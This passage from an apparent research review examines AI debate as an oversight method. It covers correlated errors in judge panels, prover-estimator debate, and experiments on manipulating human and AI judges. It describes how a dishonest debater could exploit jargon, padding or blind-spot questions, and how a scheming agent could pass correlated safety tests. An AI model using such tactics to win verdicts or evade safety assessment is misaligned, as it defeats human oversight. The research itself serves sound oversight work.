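The forum post is mistaken in calling a total blind spot the worst case. At the same error rate and correlation, a total blind spot makes the panel wrong on 11 questions in 1,000, about a fifth as many as the near-even splits do. Misleading every judge on a question adds much more correlation than misleading just over half of them, so a given correlation allows fewer questions that mislead every judge. A total blind spot is the worst case only for unanimous verdicts, where replacing the ½ in the formula with 1 gives 1.1%, exactly the share of questions in the blind spot.

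Requiring two thirds of the votes for a verdict, and counting anything closer as undecided, lowers the bound on wrong verdicts from 5.3% to 2.7%. It also leaves some questions undecided that would otherwise have been judged correctly. A higher threshold helps with questions that divide the judges, but no threshold can correct an error that all the judges share.

The same two measurements also fit a panel that makes no mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 19.5% chance of error on half the questions and a 0.5% chance on the other half. The average error rate and the correlation are again about 0.1, but judges are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a large enough panel is always right. The effective-number formula counts a panel with these measurements as ten independent votes. Ten independent judges, with a coin toss to break ties, would be wrong only 0.09% of the time.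 Treating a panel with these measurements as ten independent judges could understate its error rate by a factor of about 60.

When correlation is high, a simpler limit is tighter. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the judges are wrong, so the majority can't be wrong more than twice as often as the average judge. At an error rate of 10%, this limit is the tighter one once ρ passes about 0.44. A panel can come close to this limit. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, 51% of judges are wrong on each of 196 and nobody is wrong on the rest. The average judge gets about 100 questions wrong, while a large panel gets 196 wrong.

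These bounds hold only for the mix of questions on which the designer measured *e* and ρ. A dishonest debater who can choose among questions will look for the 53 that the panel gets wrong.

### Majority votes over evidence in prover-estimator debate

All these calculations also apply to pieces of evidence in place of judges. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can use votes among pieces of evidence to make long arguments more robust.

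The protocol is a response to obfuscated arguments. In one example, the debaters know from a fast test that a very large number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims about the ranges is false, but nobody can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, the honest debater must choose one to challenge and will probably choose a true one.

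In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers the question and breaks the argument for that answer into smaller claims. The estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the next round. In the last round, the judge answers a leaf question, which tests the estimator's final probability. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and later rounds are worth more.

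Suppose the dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Any claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten points off and the prover gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always find estimates that the prover can't reliably exploit.

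An honest prover can struggle to correct many small errors in an estimator's probabilities. If an argument depends on 100 true claims, an estimator who gives each a probability of 0.99 and treats them as independent will give the conclusion a probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The conclusion is actually certain, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover has no large error to challenge.

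Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. In the version their main theorem uses, an argument is stable at a tolerance δ if changing the probability of every smaller claim by less than δ always changes the probability of the conclusion by less than δ/2. They compare this to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. The chain of 100 claims is not stable, because changing the probability of each claim by about 0.01 changes the probability of the conclusion by 0.63, far above the limit of 0.005.

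Voting can repair the argument. Suppose five pieces of evidence support each of the 100 claims and the majority decides. If the estimator gives each piece a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is about one in 100,000. The whole conclusion then has a probability of 99.9%, a change of only 0.001, so the argument passes. The theorem behind this requires each piece of evidence to be very likely right whatever the other pieces show. Evidence that is right only two thirds of the time would also work, if there were enough of it.

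Without voting, an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because an honest prover may lose but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Voting makes safety depend on the evidence being independent. It changes the question that the debate settles, because a majority of the evidence now decides each claim. If the evidence isn't independent, the majority may be wrong, in which case a debate that settles the new question correctly gives the wrong answer to the original one.

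Suppose the claim is that the payment library rounds correctly, and the prover supports it with the official documentation, a tutorial, a forum answer, a comment in the code and a textbook. If the other four sources are all based on the documentation, the five votes provide no more evidence than one. If the documentation is also out of date, all five are wrong. The argument is still stable, because small changes to the estimates don't overturn a unanimous vote, and the prover can win with it. In the original protocol, a low average score for the prover indicates that training has failed, but here the score would not be low.

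Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that nobody can verify the independence condition by questioning the judge. The judge's answers show only whether the five sources agree, and the judge would answer yes five times whether the sources found the truth separately or copied the same error. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where each source got its information. The debaters could argue about that too, and the honest side might point out that the tutorial quotes the documentation word for word. But the judge would then have to decide whether the sources are independent, or whether people's doubts about them are correlated, and could be systematically wrong about this as well. The paper leaves open how to verify independence in general.

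As a partial defence, the forum post proposes auditing many past debates with the same prover to estimate the correlation between pieces of evidence, calculating the worst case, and refusing to rely on the vote if the result is too high. The calculation can be done without knowing what causes the correlation, but it requires debates with known answers. A patient prover could also supply independent evidence until it had built a good record.

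### Combining correlated research into a safety assessment

The evidence for an AI system's safety raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the research agents don't sabotage the work and every individual paper is sound.

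They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But if all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, they can all be misleading together.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that an agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The same ten passes then leave the probability at about 9%, and more papers based on the same theory can't bring it below 9%.

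Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may share weights, training data and a reward model whose biases they all inherit. Reviewers share human biases, and different papers often use the same methods and concepts. Human research has some of these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the correlations to be stronger when copies of one model do much of the research. They also expect agents to produce far more papers, which makes complicated correlations easier to miss.

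Checking papers in pairs may not reveal that their errors are dependent. Suppose that either all of three papers are right or exactly two are wrong, and that these four cases are equally likely. Each paper is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But a majority of the three is wrong three quarters of the time, compared with half for independent papers. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

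Debate doesn't yet solve this problem. According to Bowkis and colleagues, it breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the parts are true. In a safety assessment, the answer to each part is a probability, and combining these probabilities correctly requires knowing how their errors are related. A judge could assess all ten papers perfectly and still reach a far too confident conclusion by combining the results incorrectly.

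Using fewer papers would make the correlations simpler, but if an agent chooses which papers matter, people have to trust its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest training agents to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more thoroughly. The score for each attempt would depend on how well a separate agent could predict the original findings from the new studies alone. They also propose testing agents on forecasts of related events, where the outcomes eventually show whether an agent allowed for the correlations correctly.

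## Measuring which biases move a human judge's verdict

Suppose people judge 1,000 debates and pick the wrong side in 400. That error rate alone doesn't show how many of the mistakes are random and how many come from features of the arguments that reliably persuade people, whichever side uses them.

### Telling bias from noise

To test whether jargon impresses judges, a researcher might rewrite the dishonest debater's speeches in technical language and check whether accuracy falls. A fall from 60% to 50% could mean that the jargon impressed the judges, or only that it confused them, since confused judges who guess are right half the time.

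To find out, the researcher makes a second set of debates in which the honest debater uses the jargon, and randomly assigns judges to the versions, so that the two explanations predict different results.

| | Nobody uses jargon | Honest debater uses jargon | Dishonest debater uses jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon impresses judges | 60% right | 70% right | 50% right |
| Jargon confuses judges | 60% right | 50% right | 50% right |

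Half the difference between the last two columns measures the bias, which is ten points if jargon impresses judges and zero if it only confuses them. Random errors cancel out because a judge who guesses is equally likely to pick either side.

If jargon impresses judges, they are right 60% of the time on average across the last two columns, the same as when nobody uses jargon. A researcher who compared only these averages would miss the bias and conclude that jargon was harmless.

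When each person judges only one debate, the experiment measures the average bias across judges, not the bias of any individual. A ten-point shift in verdicts might come from a minority who are always swayed by jargon, or from a slight bias in every judge. A panel can outvote the minority. The shared bias is more dangerous when verdicts are close, because lowering every judge's chance of favoring one side from 55% to 45% reverses a large panel's likely verdict.

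### Four manipulations in detective debates

Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment on debate, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, the honest AI debater accuses the real culprit and its opponent accuses an innocent suspect. Each speaks three times, first to recount facts that suit its case, then to argue, and then to rebut. Neither may invent evidence. The judge reads the debate but not the story.

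In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The honest debater can point to the marks that a guest's high heels left in the carpet, while the dishonest debater can point to a colonel's baggy suit, with pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

The team chose four biases that at least two earlier reviews had discussed and that a debater could exploit through wording.

| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
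|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to facts from its opening speech and builds the case around them | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as misstating the opponent's claim and attacking the misstatement | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses legal or technical language that adds no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Uses more words and adds a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

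For each story, the team produced one debate without manipulation. They then applied each manipulation to one side at a time, in two versions, for a total of 68 debates, 64 of them manipulated. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who read too fast or couldn't recall what the story was about. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by picking the side that accused the culprit.

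When the first speaker used a manipulation, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Half of that gap is the main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using the manipulation. Chance alone would rarely produce a shift this large (p = 0.002).

The manipulations hardly changed judges' accuracy. Judges were right in 37 of the 72 verdicts (about 51%) on debates without manipulation and in 153 of the 297 (about 52%) on manipulated ones. The manipulations changed who won, but they helped honest debaters about as much as they hurt them.

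The experiment doesn't show which manipulation to guard against first. All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone, and the differences between them are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.96). Each estimate comes from about 75 judges. If the true shift for a single manipulation is 8.6 points, a researcher would need to test that manipulation with roughly 250 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

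The estimate for length is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The other three manipulations mostly change how a debater presents its case, but the longer speeches contain an additional reason, and a judge who gives it some weight is not necessarily biased.

Few judges recognized the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a debate without manipulation. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and only 11% named the type of manipulation. One judge read a version of the necklace debate in which the dishonest side had padded its speeches. The judge found the point about the colonel's pockets more persuasive than the one about the carpet marks and didn't mention the padding.

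Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing a manipulation may help people resist it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Judges who said they were familiar with the type of manipulation in their debate chose the manipulated side as often as other judges. More confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen it.

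### Screened manipulations and a silent opponent

Before showing any debate to people, Liu and colleagues gave it to six AI judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version and repeated the test. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies only to manipulations that had already worked on an AI, and unscreened jargon or padding would probably have less effect.

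This screening is a serious flaw if the goal is to measure how much jargon sways people in general. It matters less for debate, because training also discards the arguments that fail. A debater in training would have far more attempts than this experiment used and would learn from the verdicts of the judge it actually faces, so its manipulations could be stronger than the ones tested here.

A bigger problem is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal, and kept the other side's speeches word for word. An honest debater could therefore never tell the judge that a technical phrase meant nothing, or that its own claim had been misstated. Debate relies on such objections, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would help. The team also never tested debates in which both sides used manipulations,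 as two trained debaters presumably would, and the advantages might then cancel.

The 8.6-point shift is good evidence that style can move verdicts when the underlying case stays nearly the same, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what judges would face in practice. Screening and the silent opponent probably make the shift larger than it would be for ordinary speeches, while the lack of training on human verdicts makes it smaller than a determined debater might achieve.

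The baseline for this shift is less clear. With no manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, more than the 66.9% who did so when the first speaker used a manipulation. At face value, using a manipulation raised the second speaker's share of verdicts by 21 points but lowered the first speaker's by four. Only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation, so this asymmetry could be due to chance. The team's statistical model estimates a baseline of 61% choosing the first speaker, assuming that a manipulation helps either speaker by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The comparison between the two manipulated groups doesn't need this assumption and is the stronger part of the result.

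Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second, which they interpret as an effect of speaking order. But each story was run in only one order. The honest debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may simply have been easier to judge. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges tend to favour the second speaker instead. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

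These judges were barely more accurate than a coin toss even without manipulation, and people who have little other basis for a decision may be easier to sway. In the fitted model, a manipulation multiplies the odds of a verdict by about 1.4. If the same factor applied to a judge who was otherwise 90% likely to be right, a manipulation by the dishonest side would lower that to about 86%. Nobody has tested whether it applies, but style probably matters less in a debate that ends in an easy question for the judge than in one about a detective story.

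### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because it is hard to produce through wording alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied it in people checking an AI's answers, where the belief at issue was that the AI was probably right.

Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts of an influential 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. This seemed to show that ordinary people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. The transcripts included 399 attempts at questions of factual knowledge. Accuracy was highest among people who sent the chatbot no messages, and people who ended up with the right answer sent an average of 4.5,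 compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 70% of those 20 and 70% of the other 80. This person would score 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76, beating the chatbot's 70 without evaluating any arguments. The advantage disappears if the chatbot also answers all 20 of those questions correctly.

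The message counts are only suggestive evidence, since people may ask more about questions they find hard. But the same experiment included questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so they couldn't have known the answers beforehand. On those questions, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy, as we would expect if the explanation were right.

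Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary study with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants only talked to the model and scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its earlier answers. The other half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, in effect a one-turn debate. They scored 73%, not significantly different from 75%.

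The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that on questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the overall difference between the groups wasn't significant. Still, the comparison bears more directly on debate than anything else in the study, and it suggests that hearing the other side helps people catch errors.

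Participants in the main study were paid more and had more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these made no significant difference: participants scored 73% with them and 74% without.

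Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even on questions where it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a second wave, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Some said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant couldn't work out a legal question and sided with the AI because it was usually right.

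Under this procedure, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. The research still had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Deferring to GPT-4 was also sensible on average, since always copying it would have scored 75%, but a person who defers can't supply the corrections that training needs on the other 25%.

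Unlike the jargon experiment, the main study showed everyone the same GPT-4 answer to a given question, so GPT-4's influence is hard to separate from the question's difficulty. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones on which online sources mislead people anyway. Giving some participants the correct answer and others an incorrect answer to the same question would separate the two effects. Ten people who worked without any AI scored 73%, about the same as everyone else, but that group is too small to be conclusive.

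Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates of more than one turn, and they caution that the bias may be weaker under stronger methods of oversight. The bias could affect a debate whenever the judge knows or can guess which answer the AI would give if asked directly. In a debate about whether an AI system is safe, for example, the judge will usually know what the system says about itself. If the system is generally reliable, the judge may lean towards that answer before either side speaks.

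### Debate with judges who hold mistaken beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges assessed 121 claims about the disease, each of which the researchers could check against the scientific literature.

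The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent. The consultant argued for the correct answer about half the time. In both conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from scientific sources over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
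|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Part of that gap was there at the start, and accuracy improved about eight points more with debate. The published version adds claims about climate change, and in its abstract Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at 4–10% across the two subjects.

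Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points each. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy made their judgments worse. The advantage was 4.7 points for sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The sceptics' improvement is encouraging, but it is a mild test of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. The sceptics started only two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general views can't often have misled them about these particular claims. The results for judges who began with a wrong answer are more informative. After a debate, 62% of those with low initial confidence switched to the right answer, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. The strongly held mistakes most resemble the trusting judge's faith in documentation, and debate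 would need to correct them to remove systematic error.

Judges who began strongly confident in a correct answer abandoned it less often after a debate (13%) than after a consultancy (27%). Judges' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after debate these judges had only a slight idea of when they were right.

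The contrast with Recchia and colleagues comes partly from the baselines the two teams used. Rahman and colleagues had consultants argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score about 50%. In the main study by Recchia and colleagues, the AI chose its own answer, and a judge who always agreed with it would score 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a frontier model.

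The results also fit with those of Liu and colleagues. Rahman's debaters could answer each other's points, and nobody told them to exploit a particular bias. Their most common tactic was to cite conflicting evidence. Under such conditions, a debate can inform people who could still be swayed by jargon or padding if a debater used them. Carro and colleagues likewise found that debate raised the accuracy of single human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, with debaters that had not been trained to exploit the judge.

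### Average accuracy and the worst question

All these results are averages over questions that researchers picked, so they give little idea of how badly judges would do on the worst question a dishonest debater could find.

The detective stories give some evidence of how much accuracy varies by question. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about a missing quarterback, 66% about the necklace, 51% about a stolen trophy and 29% about a missing briefcase. The 43-point gap between the best and worst story is five times the shift that Liu and colleagues got from manipulating the arguments. A dishonest debater could gain far more by choosing the right question than by choosing the right style, and could also combine the two.

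In the COVID-19 experiment, 70% accuracy after debate could mean that 70% of people would judge each of the 121 claims correctly, or that everyone would be right about the same 85 claims and wrong about the other 36. In the second case, a dishonest debater could win every debate about those 36 claims. The actual pattern of errors is probably somewhere between these two.

The data can't show which is closer, because there were fewer than four debates per claim. Suppose each claim had four judges and every judge had a 70% chance of being right. By luck alone, at least three of the four would be wrong on about ten of the 121 claims. A researcher who listed the worst-scoring claims would therefore have trouble telling real weaknesses from bad luck. The detective experiment has the same limitation, with about five judges for each manipulated debate.

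A researcher can deal with this by using one group of judges to find suspicious questions and a new group to test them. If only 40% of people are right about a question, the second step needs about 200 judges to have a good chance of showing that most people get it wrong. Researchers can't check every question this way, so they have to test kinds of questions and arguments and hope that the weaknesses within each kind are similar.

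Bowkis and colleagues point out that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. To expose such mistakes, a more demanding experiment would reward skilled debaters for winning with false answers on questions they chose themselves. It would give the honest side every chance to reply, and measure accuracy on those questions using judges who hadn't seen them before.

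## Choosing a panel whose members err differently

A panel can correct only mistakes that most of its members don't share, so its designer has to consider who sits on it as well as how many. The designer also has to decide whether members vote separately or talk first, whether confident votes count for more, and whether to use people, AI models or both.

### The case for a diverse jury

In their paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that juries could make the judge harder to exploit, because a dishonest debater would need a question that most of the jurors get wrong, rather than one that a single judge gets wrong.

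Suppose each judge is consistently wrong on 10% of questions, and the dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 10,000 questions. With one judge, the debater has about 1,000 questions to exploit. With nine judges who err independently, a majority is wrong on only about nine questions. With 21 such judges, there is little more than a 1% chance that a majority is wrong on even one.

No real panel has completely unrelated blind spots, so these figures show the most that diversity could do. The jurors also all have to differ from one another, because if two of three share a blind spot, the third can't outvote them on questions it affects. A juror who thinks differently but is usually wrong makes the panel worse.

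Carro and colleagues say the argument for juries left four questions open: whether jurors know when they are right, how diverse they need to be, whether they should discuss the case, and whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury. Their experiments provide the first evidence on each.

### Single judges with correct and mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, black hole images and nuclear fusion. Each participant first chose between two general statements about a subject, one true and one false. People who chose the false one held a mistaken belief that made further false claims seem more plausible to them.

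In one debate, the honest debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The dishonest debater argued that the government had funded exploratory research and then given up. A judge who thinks no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably will tend to believe the dishonest debater.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each made three statements of up to 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed. Before and after reading the debate, the judge chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed decisions from 507 people across all the experiments.

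| Single human judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73.

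The improvement is more certain than the final accuracy, since 53 right answers out of 92 is within the range coin tosses would often produce. Confusion might explain some of the improvement, because someone who starts with a 20% chance of being right and ends up guessing will be right half the time. But confusion should have made the people with correct beliefs less accurate, and they did slightly better after the debate.

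Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading it. The debate may have changed their general belief, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

Even after hearing the honest side, people with the mistaken belief were right only 44.4% of the time. This is the most important figure in the table for someone choosing a panel, because a large panel of such people would be less accurate than one of them alone.

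### Voting and confidence

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read a debate on the same question into 72 groups of three. They formed the groups after collecting everyone's answers, and the members never met. Most members held the correct general belief in half the groups and the mistaken one in the other half.

| Way of counting votes | Right before debate | Right after debate |
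|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both methods gained 19.4 percentage points, more than any other procedure in the study, though part of that gain probably comes from a low starting point. The votes came from three experiments with 324 participants, of whom about 48% were right before the debate and 59% afterwards. Voting seems to have amplified people's mistakes before the debate and their correct answers after it. After the debate, a simple vote of three was about four points more accurate than one person.

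The members' prior beliefs mattered far more. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and in 41.7% of groups where most had started with the mistaken one.

Under confidence weighting, a judge with a confidence of 90 outweighs two opponents with confidences of 40 each. After the debate, weighting by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. It had also been ahead by two groups before the debate, but this difference is too small to favour either method.

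Better evidence suggests that judges' confidence partly predicts their accuracy. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy by only one more percentage point and left 28% of the judgments.

However, the rise in confidence after consultancy shows that an AI can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the single-judge debates, people with the mistaken belief ended up slightly more confident than people with the correct one (70 versus 66), although they were right far less often. If votes are weighted by confidence, a debater can gain by making its supporters more certain, without winning new ones.

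UK AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to a judge's less confident choices and giving less weight to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second approach requires a record of each judge's answers to questions with known answers. A debater can't alter that record during a debate, but it may be a poor guide to questions unlike those it covers.

### Whether judges should talk to each other

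The discussion experiments used separate groups of people. In one, 127 people read a debate and answered alone, then joined a chat room with one to three others. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the room after three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion, and seven switched away from it.

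Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of small-group discussion improved collective accuracy. In the Carro study, however, discussion mainly made people more certain. Among those with mistaken beliefs, average confidence rose from 63 to 68, while accuracy stayed at 48%. Anyone who plans to weight votes by confidence should therefore record that confidence before judges talk.

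Another 105 people held their discussion with two AI models, one assigned to each answer. Their accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, and neither change was significant. Because the models argued for assigned answers, the experiment doesn't test a panel on which people and models both act as judges. Abels and Lenaerts, however, found that in groups of two to sixteen, mixtures of people and models did better than people alone or models alone. The models were more accurate individually, while the people differed more from one another.

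### Panels of AI judges

AI judges often know the answers to such questions before the debate starts. When the judges weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. To study mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues told each AI judge to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. They then built panels of three and seven judges in which one belief had a majority of one. Some panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the diverse panels used five models and gave their members different invented backgrounds.

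| Type of panel and procedure | Final accuracy, three judges | Final accuracy, seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, simple vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies of one model, weighted vote | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Copies of one model, discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Diverse, discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Copies of one model, forced consensus | 44.0% | not tested |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was significant. For panels that voted, the design made a large improvement from adding judges almost impossible. After a debate, single copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 93% of the time when given the correct belief and 8% when given the mistaken one. Most panels therefore voted for whatever their majority had been told, and half the panels had a mistaken majority. Even if the judges otherwise erred independently, panels would on average be right about 51% of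 the time with three members and 52% with seven. The experiment shows that extra judges can't fix a mistaken belief that most of the panel shares, but it provides little evidence about panels in which most members start out correct.

Discussion improved the diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Panels of seven copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Diverse panels of three also seemed to benefit more than panels of three copies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

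In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. This pressure to conform does harm when correct judges give way more readily than mistaken ones, as they did in these panels. A correct judge in the minority gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while a mistaken judge in the minority adopted it 18% of the time. In diverse panels of seven the pattern reversed, with correct judges in the minority giving up the right answer 11% of the time and mistaken ones adopting it 28% of the time.

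Requiring the panel to agree put more pressure on minority judges, who then switched 54% of the time. The accuracy of three-judge panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The loss came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A designer who wants a single verdict will get a more accurate one by counting separate votes than by having judges talk until they agree.

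Carro and colleagues call all their panel results preliminary. The diverse panels differed from the others in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so either could explain the benefit. Those panels were also more accurate before the debate began. The researchers tried only two panel sizes, and they never tested simple voting on a diverse AI panel, which would be the most direct test of the argument for juries. They wrote the statements themselves and had no outside experts check them. They also assigned the statements to the debaters, so no debater could look for a question on which a particular panel was weak.

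### How much AI judges' errors overlap

The cheapest panel is one model asked several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such panels on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead AI judges. Errors in repeated votes by the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 in the MiniMax family. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. At a correlation of 0.94, even an unlimited number of votes is equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes under the standard formula.

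Mixing model families reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a larger test, in which nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected from independent errors.

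The nine-model panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two further tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what it would have been if the judges had voted independently, even with access to the correct answers. The first five judges supplied nearly all the independent information.

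*SLMJury* (2026) gives a similar result for small models. The best of the ten three-judge juries drawn from the five best judges scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Jury selection can still help in some settings. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), juries chosen separately for each question did better than fixed ones.

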